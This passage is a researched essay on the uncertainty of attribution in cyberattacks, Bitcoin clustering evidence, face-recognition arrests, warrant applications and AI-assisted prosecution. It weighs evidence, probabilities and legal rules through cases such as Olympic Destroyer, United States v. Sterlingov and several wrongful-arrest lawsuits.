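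Rid and Buchanan want senior officials to check the analysis for weak assumptions and groupthink before accepting it. If the stakes are high enough, a separate "red team" may repeat the whole investigation. That team should start from the raw evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion, which could sway its members as the labels swayed volunteers in the face-matching experiments.

They also conclude that no technical routine can fully automate attribution. Software can now do some work that needed a person when they wrote in 2014, such as searching a photo album for a recognisable building. But their conclusion still has support, because the decisive evidence may be an intercepted phone call that the program never receives, and a government still has to decide how sure it must be before it acts.

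The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's spy agencies, takes a similar view in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). It tells analysts to consider the attackers' habits, infrastructure, malware and intent, along with information from outside sources, and to attach a confidence level to the result:

- **High:** the evidence points to the culprit beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative.
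- **Moderate:** the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- **Low:** more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

These phrases resemble the standards of proof in court, but no defence lawyer has tested the evidence. Companies use the same labels differently. Sophos' *Confidence Assessment* defines high confidence mainly by the quality of the sources and reasoning, and says a high-confidence judgment might still be wrong. Neither definition gives a percentage. Agencies do not appear to publish how often their high-confidence attributions proved correct, whereas a bank can compare its fraud scores with which transactions turned out to be fraudulent.

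### Planted clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the official website and Wi-Fi, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Security researchers called it Olympic Destroyer and compared its code with older malware. The comparison suggested several possible culprits. Some fragments resembled the tools of Chinese groups, and other features resembled attacks that researchers had linked to Russia.

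The closest match was a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that one component had the same Rich header as that program. The Rich header is a hidden record, in programs built with Microsoft's tools, of the tool versions that built them. A system that simply named the closest match would have identified North Korea as the culprit.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated tools from the 1990s, but the code had features of a much newer version. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Without relying on the malware's code, Michael Matonis of FireEye traced the web infrastructure behind booby-trapped documents sent to Olympic targets and connected it to the 2016 hacking of American state election boards.

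About two weeks after the ceremony, anonymous US officials told The Washington Post that Russian military spies had attacked the games and tried to make North Korea look responsible. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, over this and other attacks, and Britain also publicly blamed the GRU. Russia denies involvement, and the evidence has not been tested at trial.

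An exact match can be weak evidence when attackers have a reason to forge it. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators put the chance that Lazarus was responsible at 40% before they see the header. Real Lazarus malware would carry this header 90% of the time, and other groups' malware would carry it by accident once in 10,000 times. The match then raises the probability to 99.98%. But if one in five of the other possible attackers would deliberately copy the header, the match raises it only to 75%. Better matching software would not solve this problem, because it reduces only accidental matches.

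Kaspersky discovered the forgery because the forger was careless. If he had built the program with the old tools, the header would have matched the code, and Kaspersky would have found nothing wrong.

### When to publish a name

A false flag can work without fooling an intelligence service. The Cipher Brief describes the aim as undermining public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. Withdrawing a mistaken accusation would damage that confidence further, so a government has a reason not to admit the mistake. It has more reason if allies have repeated the accusation, if ministers have imposed sanctions because of it, or if explaining the error could expose the secret source that revealed it. Unless prosecutors bring charges or ministers impose sanctions, the accused may have no court in which to demand the evidence.

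Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the government's goal, which may be to deter the attackers, establish what behaviour is unacceptable, disrupt an operation or help other potential victims protect themselves. Disrupting an operation and helping potential victims do not always require a name. Rid and Buchanan report that two spying operations, Miniduke and Icefog, disappeared after Kaspersky described them in 2013 without identifying even a suspected country. When the American company Mandiant did name a Chinese army unit that year, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after the report.

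These are a few cases without a control group, so they cannot show how much naming a culprit adds, but they suggest a staged approach like the one for bank accounts. A government or company can publish the malware's signature and the attackers' internet addresses at once, so that others can block them, and withhold the name until a review is complete. This first step can do harm if one of the addresses is Marsh's router, but unblocking an address is much easier than withdrawing an accusation. Publishing also has a disadvantage for investigators, because the attackers learn that someone is watching.

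On 13 April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence (GRU) officers in The Hague, in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Netherlands expelled the men but waited almost six months, until 4 October, to announce the case. By then, allies were ready to support the accusation publicly. The Dutch could show the men's passports, photographs of their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. Because they had seized this evidence from the car, they could publish it without revealing a secret source. Russia rejected the allegations.

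Some decisions cannot wait for a full investigation. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events may move faster than investigators and that attribution gets worse with less time. A government must decide who attacked it before it can retaliate, though not before it strengthens its defences. The pressure to name a culprit quickly is therefore greatest when a government wants to retaliate, which is also the response that would do the most harm if it named the wrong one.

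### The dispute over evidence

In 2016 the US government blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that the official statement gave no evidence and that intelligence agencies later stated their conclusion with "high confidence". *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a survey by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and very few include a level of confidence.

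A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2015 that accusations that states organised and carried out wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The norm is not binding and does not specify how much evidence the accusing state should produce or who should see it. Britain and the United States both maintain that international law does not oblige them to disclose the evidence behind an attribution.

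Kristen Eichensehr, an American law professor, argues for a firmer rule in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020). She accepts that politics will largely determine whether a state publicly names a culprit, but thinks international law should require any state that does so to release enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. Olympic Destroyer shows how that could work. Many people might have doubted the company that exposed the forged header because it was Russian, but any researcher with a copy of the malware could repeat the comparison. The rule would be harder to apply to an accusation that rests on an intercepted call.

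Governments withhold some of their evidence because the accused could work out how it was obtained and close off the source. Other attackers would learn from it too. Rid and Buchanan consider many of these reasons good, but think officials underestimate the benefits of openness. Details make an accusation more credible, let outsiders improve on the analysis and help other organisations defend themselves. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", which lets states keep some secrets but requires them to explain their reasoning. A state can also show the secret evidence to its allies, who may then endorse the accusation. Their endorsement adds less than it seems to if they examined only material the accuser selected.

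Some people would have an independent body name the culprit. In 2017 Microsoft proposed an organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Other designs exclude governments. The University of Oxford's *Florian Egloff Publishes on the Public Attribution of Cyber Incidents* summarises the cybersecurity researcher's view that public attributions are often not transparent or verifiable. He wants international institutions, and he wants states, companies and civil society to be involved.

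A body without governments would lack the intercepts and human sources that often decide hard cases. One that relied on governments for this intelligence would see only what they chose to share. Either could still red-team public claims by testing whether the published evidence fits another suspect equally well.

### Naming the owner of a wallet

Bitcoin gives investigators an unusual advantage because every payment appears in a public ledger, although the ledger shows only addresses and amounts, not names. Police forces now analyse it as part of their daily work, according to Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022), and American agencies pay companies millions of dollars a year for help.

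Cryptocurrency addresses are grouped by software, mainly by repeatedly applying the co-spend rule, which infers that addresses funding the same payment have a single owner. If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, all three join one cluster. An investigator might then buy something from an illegal market to learn one of its addresses, and the whole cluster containing that address is labeled with the market's name.

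A single false link can attach one person's addresses to another's. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes "cluster collapse", in which large clusters wrongly merge, and proposes limits on merging to prevent it. Suppose each link is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others. A cluster of 1,001 addresses needs at least 1,000 links, and the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. But if ten links connect a suspect's address to the market, the chance that all ten are right is about 99%. A reviewer should therefore check the links between the suspect's address and the market instead of relying on the software's reputation or the cluster's size.

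#### The challenge in Sterlingov

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, Roman Sterlingov was accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide its origin, and of laundering $400 million, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). Two prosecution experts relied on Reactor, a clustering program made by Chainalysis. His lawyers called Reactor "junk science". They argued that Chainalysis could not state an error rate, and the company resisted their requests for its source code, as Accounting Today's *Wall Street-Backed Crypto Tracer Under Attack Ahead of Trial* reported.

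American federal judges use the *Daubert* test to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Judge Randolph Moss admitted evidence from Chainalysis's Reactor software. He acknowledged that not all of Reactor's rules had been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors, but he found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, conservative. He added that anyone could check particular clusters against the public ledger with pencil, paper and hours of work.

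That is an advantage over a similarity score for two faces, which nobody can recompute by hand. It applies less to Reactor's other rules, which look for behaviour typical of particular services. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the government treated the exact workings of these rules as sensitive because criminals who knew them could change their behaviour to avoid detection. This secrecy also makes the rules harder for a defendant's expert to test.

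The defence's expert never testified. Fortune (2024) reported that she had called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees such companies. Mastercard then withdrew her testimony, saying her own data was unverifiable. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported that an appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable.

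Clusters could show that money had moved between Sterlingov's Bitcoin addresses and Bitcoin Fog's, but this would also be true of a customer. To show that he ran the service, prosecutors needed other evidence, including an FBI analysis of overlapping internet addresses. The appeal judges examined the reliability of that analysis at a May 2026 hearing, which index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory* covered.

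Many uses of clustering are never tested against the *Daubert* standard. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* explains that evidence supporting a search warrant does not always have to meet it. A police press release that names a wallet's owner does not have to meet it either.

#### Clusters against seized records

Police sometimes seize the servers of an illegal service, and the records show which addresses belonged to it. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) used such records from the mixing service BestMixer and two illegal markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, to test Chainalysis's attributions. They first interviewed police investigators so that the tests would match how police use the tool. The tool's attributions were between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate, and fewer than 0.5% were false positives.

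Lubbertsen and colleagues call the results a reliable lower bound, meaning that the software mostly errs by missing addresses that belonged to the service. This finding supports Judge Moss's description of the software as conservative, and it came from outside researchers using records that the company did not control. An investigator can therefore put considerable trust in a link that the software reports, but can infer little from the absence of one. The missing addresses also matter to a defendant, because they might point to someone else.

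The study covers three services, and its coverage changed over time. When the researchers added a second provider, they found it difficult to generalise. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If 0.5% of the addresses in a cluster of 200,000 were wrongly included, 1,000 would belong to someone else.

### Language models and AI companies

Language models could do some of the reading that attribution requires. In *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models* (2025), Kyla Guru, Robert Moss and Mykel Kochenderfer used GPT-4, now an old model, to extract attackers' techniques from written reports. The lists were noisy and did not closely match those of human analysts, but a second program trained on them still identified the responsible groups better than a simple baseline.

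Newer models read far better, but planted clues can still mislead them. An impostor can copy a group's published techniques, and the better a model matches techniques to groups, the more predictably it will name the imitated group. Tests on famous attacks are also misleading, because the model's training data may include the published attribution. A fair test would use unpublished cases, some with forged evidence, and would count how often the model declined to name anyone.

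AI companies have a different kind of evidence because they can see how customers use their models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that attackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and assessed with high confidence that the attackers were sponsored by the Chinese state. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement.

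Critics objected that the report contained none of the internet addresses, malware samples or other technical details that would let outsiders look for the same attackers. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Some also suspected that the report was marketing, since it portrayed Claude as powerful and recommended AI for defence.

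The criticism affects the three judgments differently. Anthropic's logs are direct evidence of which accounts sent instructions to Claude and what the model did. They are weaker evidence of who employed the people behind those accounts, and the published report did not give readers enough information to judge the claim about the Chinese state. The company may have had good reasons to leave out details, such as protecting its detection methods or the victims' identities. It could still let an outside team examine the logs in confidence and report whether they support the name, the sponsor or only the misuse.

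## Arrests and warrants based on a machine match

A face match, like a cluster of Bitcoin addresses, can give investigators a name before they know whether that person did anything wrong. American police policies commonly treat a match as a lead, a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. The companies that sell the software also remind officers in nearly every user agreement that matches are only starting points, according to *Ohio Judge*, Techdirt's commentary on a murder case in Cleveland.

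The rule exists because the closest face in a database may belong to an innocent stranger, and an officer comparing the two photographs will not always notice that they show different people. In the experiments described earlier, volunteers accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches.

Techdirt compares a match to an anonymous eyewitness, and American courts required police to corroborate anonymous tips long before the software existed. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers found a man fitting that description, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court still held the search unlawful, because the accurate description showed only that the caller could see him, not that the caller knew about a gun. An officer who confirms that a matched man is about the robber's age and has a similar beard learns just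 as little about whether that man committed the robbery.

### A fraudulent cheque in Kentucky

In November 2026, a federal judge considered a case in which a detective allegedly failed to corroborate a software match. Ryan Kilmer, of Florence, Kentucky, was investigating an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque when software matched an image from the bank to Alain Vizcay Osorio, a man in Nebraska. Kilmer obtained a warrant, Osorio went to jail and a grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Accounts differ on the date of the arrest; ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts it in 2024.

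Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint alleges that Kilmer failed to verify his identity, although department policy treats a match only as a lead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

On 6 November, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

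The ruling is preliminary. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. But the rule against arresting people without probable cause is not new, even if the software is, and Meredith rejected, for now, the argument that the law was too unclear for an officer to know better.

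The indictment did not end the case either. After an indictment, federal courts in Kentucky normally presume that police had probable cause, but a plaintiff can overcome that presumption by showing that an officer knowingly or recklessly made false statements that mattered to the prosecution. Kilmer's statements to the judge and the grand jury about the match may therefore matter as much as the match itself.

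Porcha Woodruff lost a similar suit in 2025. In February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, Detroit police had arrested her for a carjacking and held her in jail for ten hours. White (2025) reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the police admitted she was the wrong suspect.

The Detroit detective, unlike Kilmer as Osorio describes him, had evidence besides the match, because the victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up. Woodruff's case had also gone further, so the judge had evidence from both sides, while Meredith had only allegations. The two decisions are therefore compatible, but together they suggest that police could easily satisfy the corroboration rule by showing a witness the photograph that the software found.

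### How the software contaminates a line-up

Suppose a robber happens to look like Colin Marsh, the plasterer from the earlier examples. Software searches ten million photographs and returns Marsh's. A detective shows the victim this photograph alongside those of five other men, and she picks Marsh.

The line-up can mislead even an honest victim with a good memory. Marsh is in it because he looks more like the robber than almost anyone else in the database, while the other five men are there because a detective thought them similar enough. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several people arrested after false matches, makes this objection in one of its Florida cases. The ACLU of Florida says the other photographs in such a line-up necessarily look less like the suspect.

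The effect can be large. In an invented example, the victim would pick the real robber 60% of the time. She might pick an innocent Marsh 10% of the time if police suspected him for an unrelated reason, such as his van having been parked nearby, but 40% of the time if they suspected him because of his face. If the chance that Marsh is the robber was 20% before the line-up, her choosing him raises it to 60% when the van led police to him, but only to 27% when the software did. Different figures would change the size of the gap, but her choice would still be weaker evidence after a software match, because it partly repeats what the software had already found.

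In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his family, over a theft from a boutique, and held him overnight. When officers showed him the surveillance images, he answered, "No, this is not me" (Jones, 2026). The security contractor who had picked him from a line-up had not seen the theft. She had only watched the recording, so she was comparing Williams's photograph with the same footage that the software had searched.

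After mistakenly picking Marsh, the victim may also come to remember his face instead of the robber's, and identify him in court a year later with complete confidence. A jury that hears both identifications may count them as two pieces of evidence.

Police could make the line-up more informative by using the software to choose the other photographs too. They could pick people who scored as high as Marsh but could not have committed the robbery, perhaps because they were in prison that day. The victim would then also find it harder to recognise the real robber. If she would pick the real robber 40% of the time and an innocent Marsh 10% of the time, her picking Marsh would raise the chance that he is the robber from 20% to 50%. That is an improvement, but still a weak basis for an arrest. The officer running the line-up should also not know which man is the suspect, so that he cannot give hints.

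### What counts as corroboration

Useful corroboration has two properties. It does not come from the resemblance, and it would probably look different if the suspect were innocent.

| Further evidence | What it adds to a match |
|---|---|
| An officer compares the same two photographs | Very little, because the score already reflects the resemblance |
| A second program searches with the same image | Little if it agrees, but a different result is a warning |
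| A witness picks the matched photograph from a line-up | Little, because the software chose a lookalike |
| The culprit and the suspect share a tattoo that the searched photograph did not show | A lot, if the tattoo is unusual |
| A phone or payment record places the suspect at the scene | A lot, unless the suspect lives or works nearby |
| Police find the stolen goods in the suspect's home | A great deal, but police may need a warrant to look |

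A second officer's confirmation, which EU law generally requires before anyone acts on a remote biometric match, falls in the first row.

The value of a location record depends on how likely the suspect's phone would be near the scene if the suspect were innocent. Suppose again that the chance of a correct match is 20%, and that the real culprit's phone would appear near the scene 80% of the time. If the suspect lives in another state, an innocent person's phone might be there once in 1,000 cases, so finding the phone there raises the chance that the match is correct to 99.5%. If the suspect works next door and the phone is there half of the time anyway, finding it raises the chance only to 29%.

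Evidence that conflicts with a machine match should lower the estimated probability that the match is correct. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, says police ignored such evidence when they arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) describes an investigation that substituted an "error-prone" system for police work. The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away and told police he had never been to the town. A search of licence plate readers found no trace of his car near the restaurant.

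The missing plate record would not have cleared Dillon, since a regular customer might arrive on foot or in someone else's car. But if the readers would have recorded a regular's car 70% of the time, the missing record would lower a 20% chance to 7%, even before anyone considered the five-hour drive. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, quotes someone, apparently an investigator, who told Dillon he was looking at the mugshot and the surveillance video and was "convinced it was you". That is the comparison in the first row of the table. Dillon's account of the investigation comes from his lawsuit, and the police may dispute it.

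In other cases, the missing check was even simpler. Police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched him to another man. Killinger says he had shown officers identification in his own name, which they could have confirmed with his fingerprints. *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*, an IBTimes UK report on his lawsuit, also mentions Angela Lipps, whom police reportedly detained over a bank fraud although she had been about 1,600 kilometres away. A few phone calls or bank records might have shown this before her arrest.

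An American city is liable for an officer's constitutional violation only if the city's own policy, custom or inadequate training caused it. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) identifies this as the central question in Killinger's claim against Reno. A department that buys face recognition without teaching officers what a match means may therefore be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one.

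### What the judge learns about the search

A judge usually decides on an arrest warrant after hearing only from the police. The suspect is not there to point out, for example, that he lives in another state, so the judge depends on the officer to include facts that weaken the case. The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, which advises American judges, acknowledges that they often have to decide quickly but calls for rigorous assessment because a warrant can deprive someone of their liberty.

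A judge cannot assess a software search that the warrant application does not mention. Criminal Legal News describes how a police report can state that officers identified a vehicle after reviewing footage and making further enquiries, when software had made the identification. Such a report may be literally true, but the defence then sees the evidence that police found later and not the step that led them to the defendant.

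In the case of Kimberlee Williams, a face recognition match passed through several people before it reached a judge. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. A bank investigator posted the suspect's image to CrimeDex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. According to The Baltimore Banner, someone on the list ran the image through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The investigator passed the match to a Montgomery County detective in a memo dated 3 March 2020. The memo, which the ACLU (2026) quotes, mentioned the software.

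The ACLU alleges that the police then obtained a warrant without investigating independently or telling the court about the software. In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked Williams's identity while she was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery, and found the Maryland warrants. She spent six months in jail, according to the ACLU of Georgia. The bank investigator and the detective may each have relied on the other to check the match. A judge who knew that the name came from software could have asked whether either of them had checked it.

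If an officer deliberately or recklessly left important facts out of a warrant application, a court can later add them back and ask whether the corrected application would still show probable cause. This test developed from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). If the corrected application falls short, a criminal court can exclude the evidence obtained with the warrant.

*State v. Tolbert* arose from a killing in Cleveland in February 2024. Police took video from a nearby shop that showed someone who matched the suspect's description. A state intelligence group searched for the face with Clearview AI, a commercial system, and the result pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert. Police then got a search warrant without disclosing the face search, and the trial judge excluded the evidence they found. The state appealed, and the ACLU of Ohio joined a brief supporting Tolbert. A contested ruling by one trial judge is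 weak precedent, but the risk of losing physical evidence in a murder case gives prosecutors a strong reason to insist that police disclose face searches.

Telling the judge that police ran a face search may not be enough. Torpey reports that Dillon, in a proposed amended complaint filed on 30 November 2026, alleges that police also had contradictory face-search results and never showed them to the judge. If an officer runs three searches and presents only the one that supports the arrest, the judge will overestimate that result's value. If the application states "93% match" without explaining the score, the judge could also mistake it for a probability of guilt.

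A useful warrant application would include the original image, the number of candidates the software returned, any conflicting results and what police did to check the match. It would also record whether a witness picked the photograph before or after the software returned it. The officer already has most of this information, so writing it down should take minutes.

### Fifteen known arrests, an unknown number of searches

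In June 2026 the ACLU of Florida counted 15 known wrongful arrests after false face matches in the United States, including Dillon's. Kimberlee Williams's arrest had been the fourteenth. Osorio's case may or may not be among the 15.

The true number is probably higher, because a case is counted only if someone discovers that police used the software and establishes that the match was wrong. That may never happen if a defendant pleads guilty to get out of jail, or if prosecutors drop the charges before his lawyer learns of the search. Many people, unlike Osorio, also cannot show that they were somewhere else.

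Calculating an error rate would also require a count of the arrests that followed a match, which no national agency collects. Police forces keep different records, and some searches take place on a casino's system or through a private mailing list. If 1,000 arrests had followed matches, the 15 known mistakes would be 1.5% of them, but if 100,000 had, they would be 0.015%. Neither critics nor the police can therefore use the 15 cases to establish how often matches are wrong.

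An officer cannot judge how far to trust a match from an error rate per search, because many searches produce no usable candidate and police may drop many candidates after a quick check. Departments could measure precision by recording every candidate they investigate and whether independent evidence later confirmed or cleared the person. Convictions alone would be an unreliable measure, since a bad line-up can help convict an innocent person.

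### The police case

Investigators use face recognition because they often have a picture of a culprit but no name. New York's police department reported that its specialists received 9,850 requests for face comparisons in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases. The technology therefore gave detectives a possible name for about a quarter of requests, even though it was less accurate then than it is now. These matches were leads rather than solved crimes, so the figures do not show how many suspects police would have missed without the software.

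In June 2018, a gunman killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland. Police caught a man at the scene, but he would not identify himself and a fingerprint search was slow. Face recognition software gave them his name, and he later pleaded guilty. Police already had evidence from the scene, so they did not need the match to prove that he was the gunman. A wrong name would have delayed them and might have sent officers to a stranger's home, but it would not have been their reason for holding him.

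A match can also lead police to evidence that a court will accept. In *People v. Reyes*, a New York burglary case, police used facial recognition software to find out who the burglar shown in videos might be. The trial judge refused a defence request to exclude testimony stemming from that search. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OK to Use Evidence Indirectly Obtained Using Facial Recognition Software* explains that the match itself may not be admissible, but police can use it to find evidence that is.

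Police can also point out that tips from the public are imperfect evidence. Without the software, they might publish the image and wait for callers to name someone. Those callers also rely on resemblance, and some may have grudges. But a face search covers more people than any caller knows, so it is better at finding both the culprit and an innocent lookalike far away. An independent check of the person's whereabouts at the time of the crime is therefore more useful, and often easier.

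The strongest objection to a strict corroboration rule is that the software might become reliable enough not to need it. The London police's live alerts had 99.5% precision, but they came from comparing passers-by with a watchlist. Searching millions of photographs for the face in a blurred still is a different task, so a detective can't use the London figure to judge how often her matches will be right. Meredith's wording makes no exception for an accurate program. If departments measured precision in real searches and found it very high, a future court might have to decide whether to allow an exception.

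### Comparing the written rules

Detroit has some of the strictest rules on line-ups. Under the city's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, police may not arrest someone based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up that directly follows it. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they may put a matched photograph in a line-up. Officers must have training in the technology's weaknesses, and the department agreed to an audit of past cases in which police used a match to get an arrest warrant.

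Kentucky's model policy puts more weight on the software and the records. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells departments to use only algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated. It also calls for a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves each department to set the percentage. Even a high minimum would not guarantee good matches, because police images may be much worse than the photographs in the tests. The record-keeping rule is probably more useful. It requires departments to keep records of all face searches in line with the rules on evidence that might help the defendant, which should cover contradictory results like those Dillon alleges.

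Kentucky police departments can also start from a policy template by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025). It limits the consequences of a proven breach to internal discipline and criminal charges. That clause cannot block a constitutional claim like Osorio's, but it seems intended to stop people from suing over a breach of the policy itself. If a department seldom disciplines its detectives, the policy may have little effect until a case reaches a federal court.

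Several states have passed statutes, which bind every department in the state and are harder to ignore.

| Rule | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit settlement (2024) | Police need independent evidence before a line-up or an arrest | It covers one city |
| Kentucky model policy | Tested software and records of all searches | Each department sets its own minimum accuracy |
| Washington statute (2020) | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, and police must tell the defendant before trial | The defendant may learn of the search only after an arrest |
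| Virginia statute (2022) | Police may not use a match to show probable cause in a warrant application | The judge may not learn of the search |
| Maryland statute (2024) | Probable cause requires additional, independently obtained evidence | Courts may have to decide whether a line-up is independent |
| New Jersey bill (2026) | It would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants | It has passed a committee but is not yet law |

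Virginia's rule forces police to find other evidence, but it could also hide the match from the judge. An officer could write that a witness picked the suspect from a line-up and leave out that a machine match put the suspect's photograph there. The judge would then give the identification too much weight. A better rule would require officers to disclose the search and forbid judges to treat the match as sufficient on its own.

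None of these rules will help much if they cover only searches the police run themselves. A casino made the match in Killinger's case, and someone on a mailing list made the one in Kimberlee Williams's. A good rule would apply to any match police rely on, whoever ran the software.

### What the rules cost investigators

Detroit's restriction on line-ups hinders detectives the most. In a street robbery with one victim and one camera, a line-up is the obvious next step after a match. Police must now find other evidence first, and sometimes there is none, so some robbers will go free.

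The number of correct arrests the rule would prevent depends on the precision of the matches, which nobody has measured. In the example above, a match followed by a line-up choice was right 27% of the time, so of every 100 such arrests the rule prevented, 73 would have been of innocent people and 27 would have been correct. But if matches were already right 90% of the time, the same line-up would raise that to about 93%, and the rule would prevent 93 correct arrests for every seven wrong ones. A department that thinks its matches are that good could support its case by publishing the outcomes.

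The rule does less harm where other evidence exists, because it then only delays the arrest. Officers can still interview the suspect, ask where he was, look for other footage or apply for phone records. A guilty suspect who learns of these steps may flee or destroy evidence. Police who fear an imminent attack can watch him while they check. In a case like Osorio's, where the crime is over and the suspect lives in another state, a delay of a few days seems worthwhile to find out whether he was ever at the bank.

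## The decision to bring criminal charges

A grand jury indicted Alain Vizcay Osorio over the fraudulent cheque, but he later showed that he had not been at the bank. Before a case like his reaches court, a prosecutor can ask for the missing verification or drop the accusation. The prosecutor usually has only a file to rely on, and software may have written or selected some of its contents.

### Enough evidence, and a good reason

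American federal prosecutors need probable cause to bring charges. The US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution* also require them to believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough for an unbiased jury to convict and for the conviction to survive an appeal. The prosecution must also serve a substantial federal interest. Prosecutors weigh the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's circumstances and the interests of victims, and should decline the case if a non-criminal remedy would be adequate. Defendants cannot enforce these principles in court.

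Prosecutors in England and Wales apply the Full Code Test from *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*, issued by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). At the evidential stage, they decide whether a reasonable court, properly directed on the law, would be more likely than not to convict. They must consider whether the evidence is admissible, reliable and credible, what the defence might be, and whether the police hold material that nobody has examined. A case that fails this stage must stop, however serious the allegation. If it passes, prosecutors consider the public interest, including the harm done, the suspect's age and whether a prosecution would be proportionate.

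To convict Colin Marsh of money laundering, a court would have to be sure that he at least suspected that the £18,400 came from crime. The bank's records show when the money arrived and when he tried to send it on, but not what he thought it was. A prosecutor considering his possible defence should find out whether he had recently sold anything, because a sale might explain the payment.

Under both tests the prosecutor predicts a verdict rather than estimating the chance that the suspect is guilty. A jury might well convict because a confident witness picked Marsh from a line-up, even if his photograph was included only because software had found that he looked like the robber. A prosecutor considering the question about reliability should notice that weakness, but only if the file records how the photograph came to be included.

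English prosecutors may also charge on reasonable suspicion alone if the case is serious, there are substantial grounds to oppose bail and other conditions are met. A bad match could then keep somebody in custody before the prosecution has enough evidence for a conviction.

### What a machine may do with the file

*Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) makes non-binding recommendations for prosecution services. It was written for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, an intergovernmental body in Santiago. Under these recommendations, AI must never fully automate or replace decisions that the law gives to prosecutors, such as charging, requesting pretrial detention or negotiating an alternative to trial. Prosecutors must also review the tools' output and correct it where necessary.

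The report allows prosecutors a good deal of help from AI. Chile's prosecutors have a system called Fiscal HeredIA that extracts names, bank accounts and telephone numbers from large numbers of documents and links them. Another kind of tool could check a case file against the office's own rules and list the investigative steps that nobody has taken. In Marsh's case, the list might show that no one had phoned the company that paid him.

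Using the program to find gaps seems safer than using it to write summaries. A wrongly reported gap leads a detective to make an unnecessary phone call, while a summary that omits an alibi may lead the prosecutor to charge an innocent person. The tool can therefore be useful for finding gaps even with low precision. Software cannot take over the rest of the work, such as deciding whether a jury would believe Marsh and whether a frightened 19-year-old who lent his account to a friend belongs in court.

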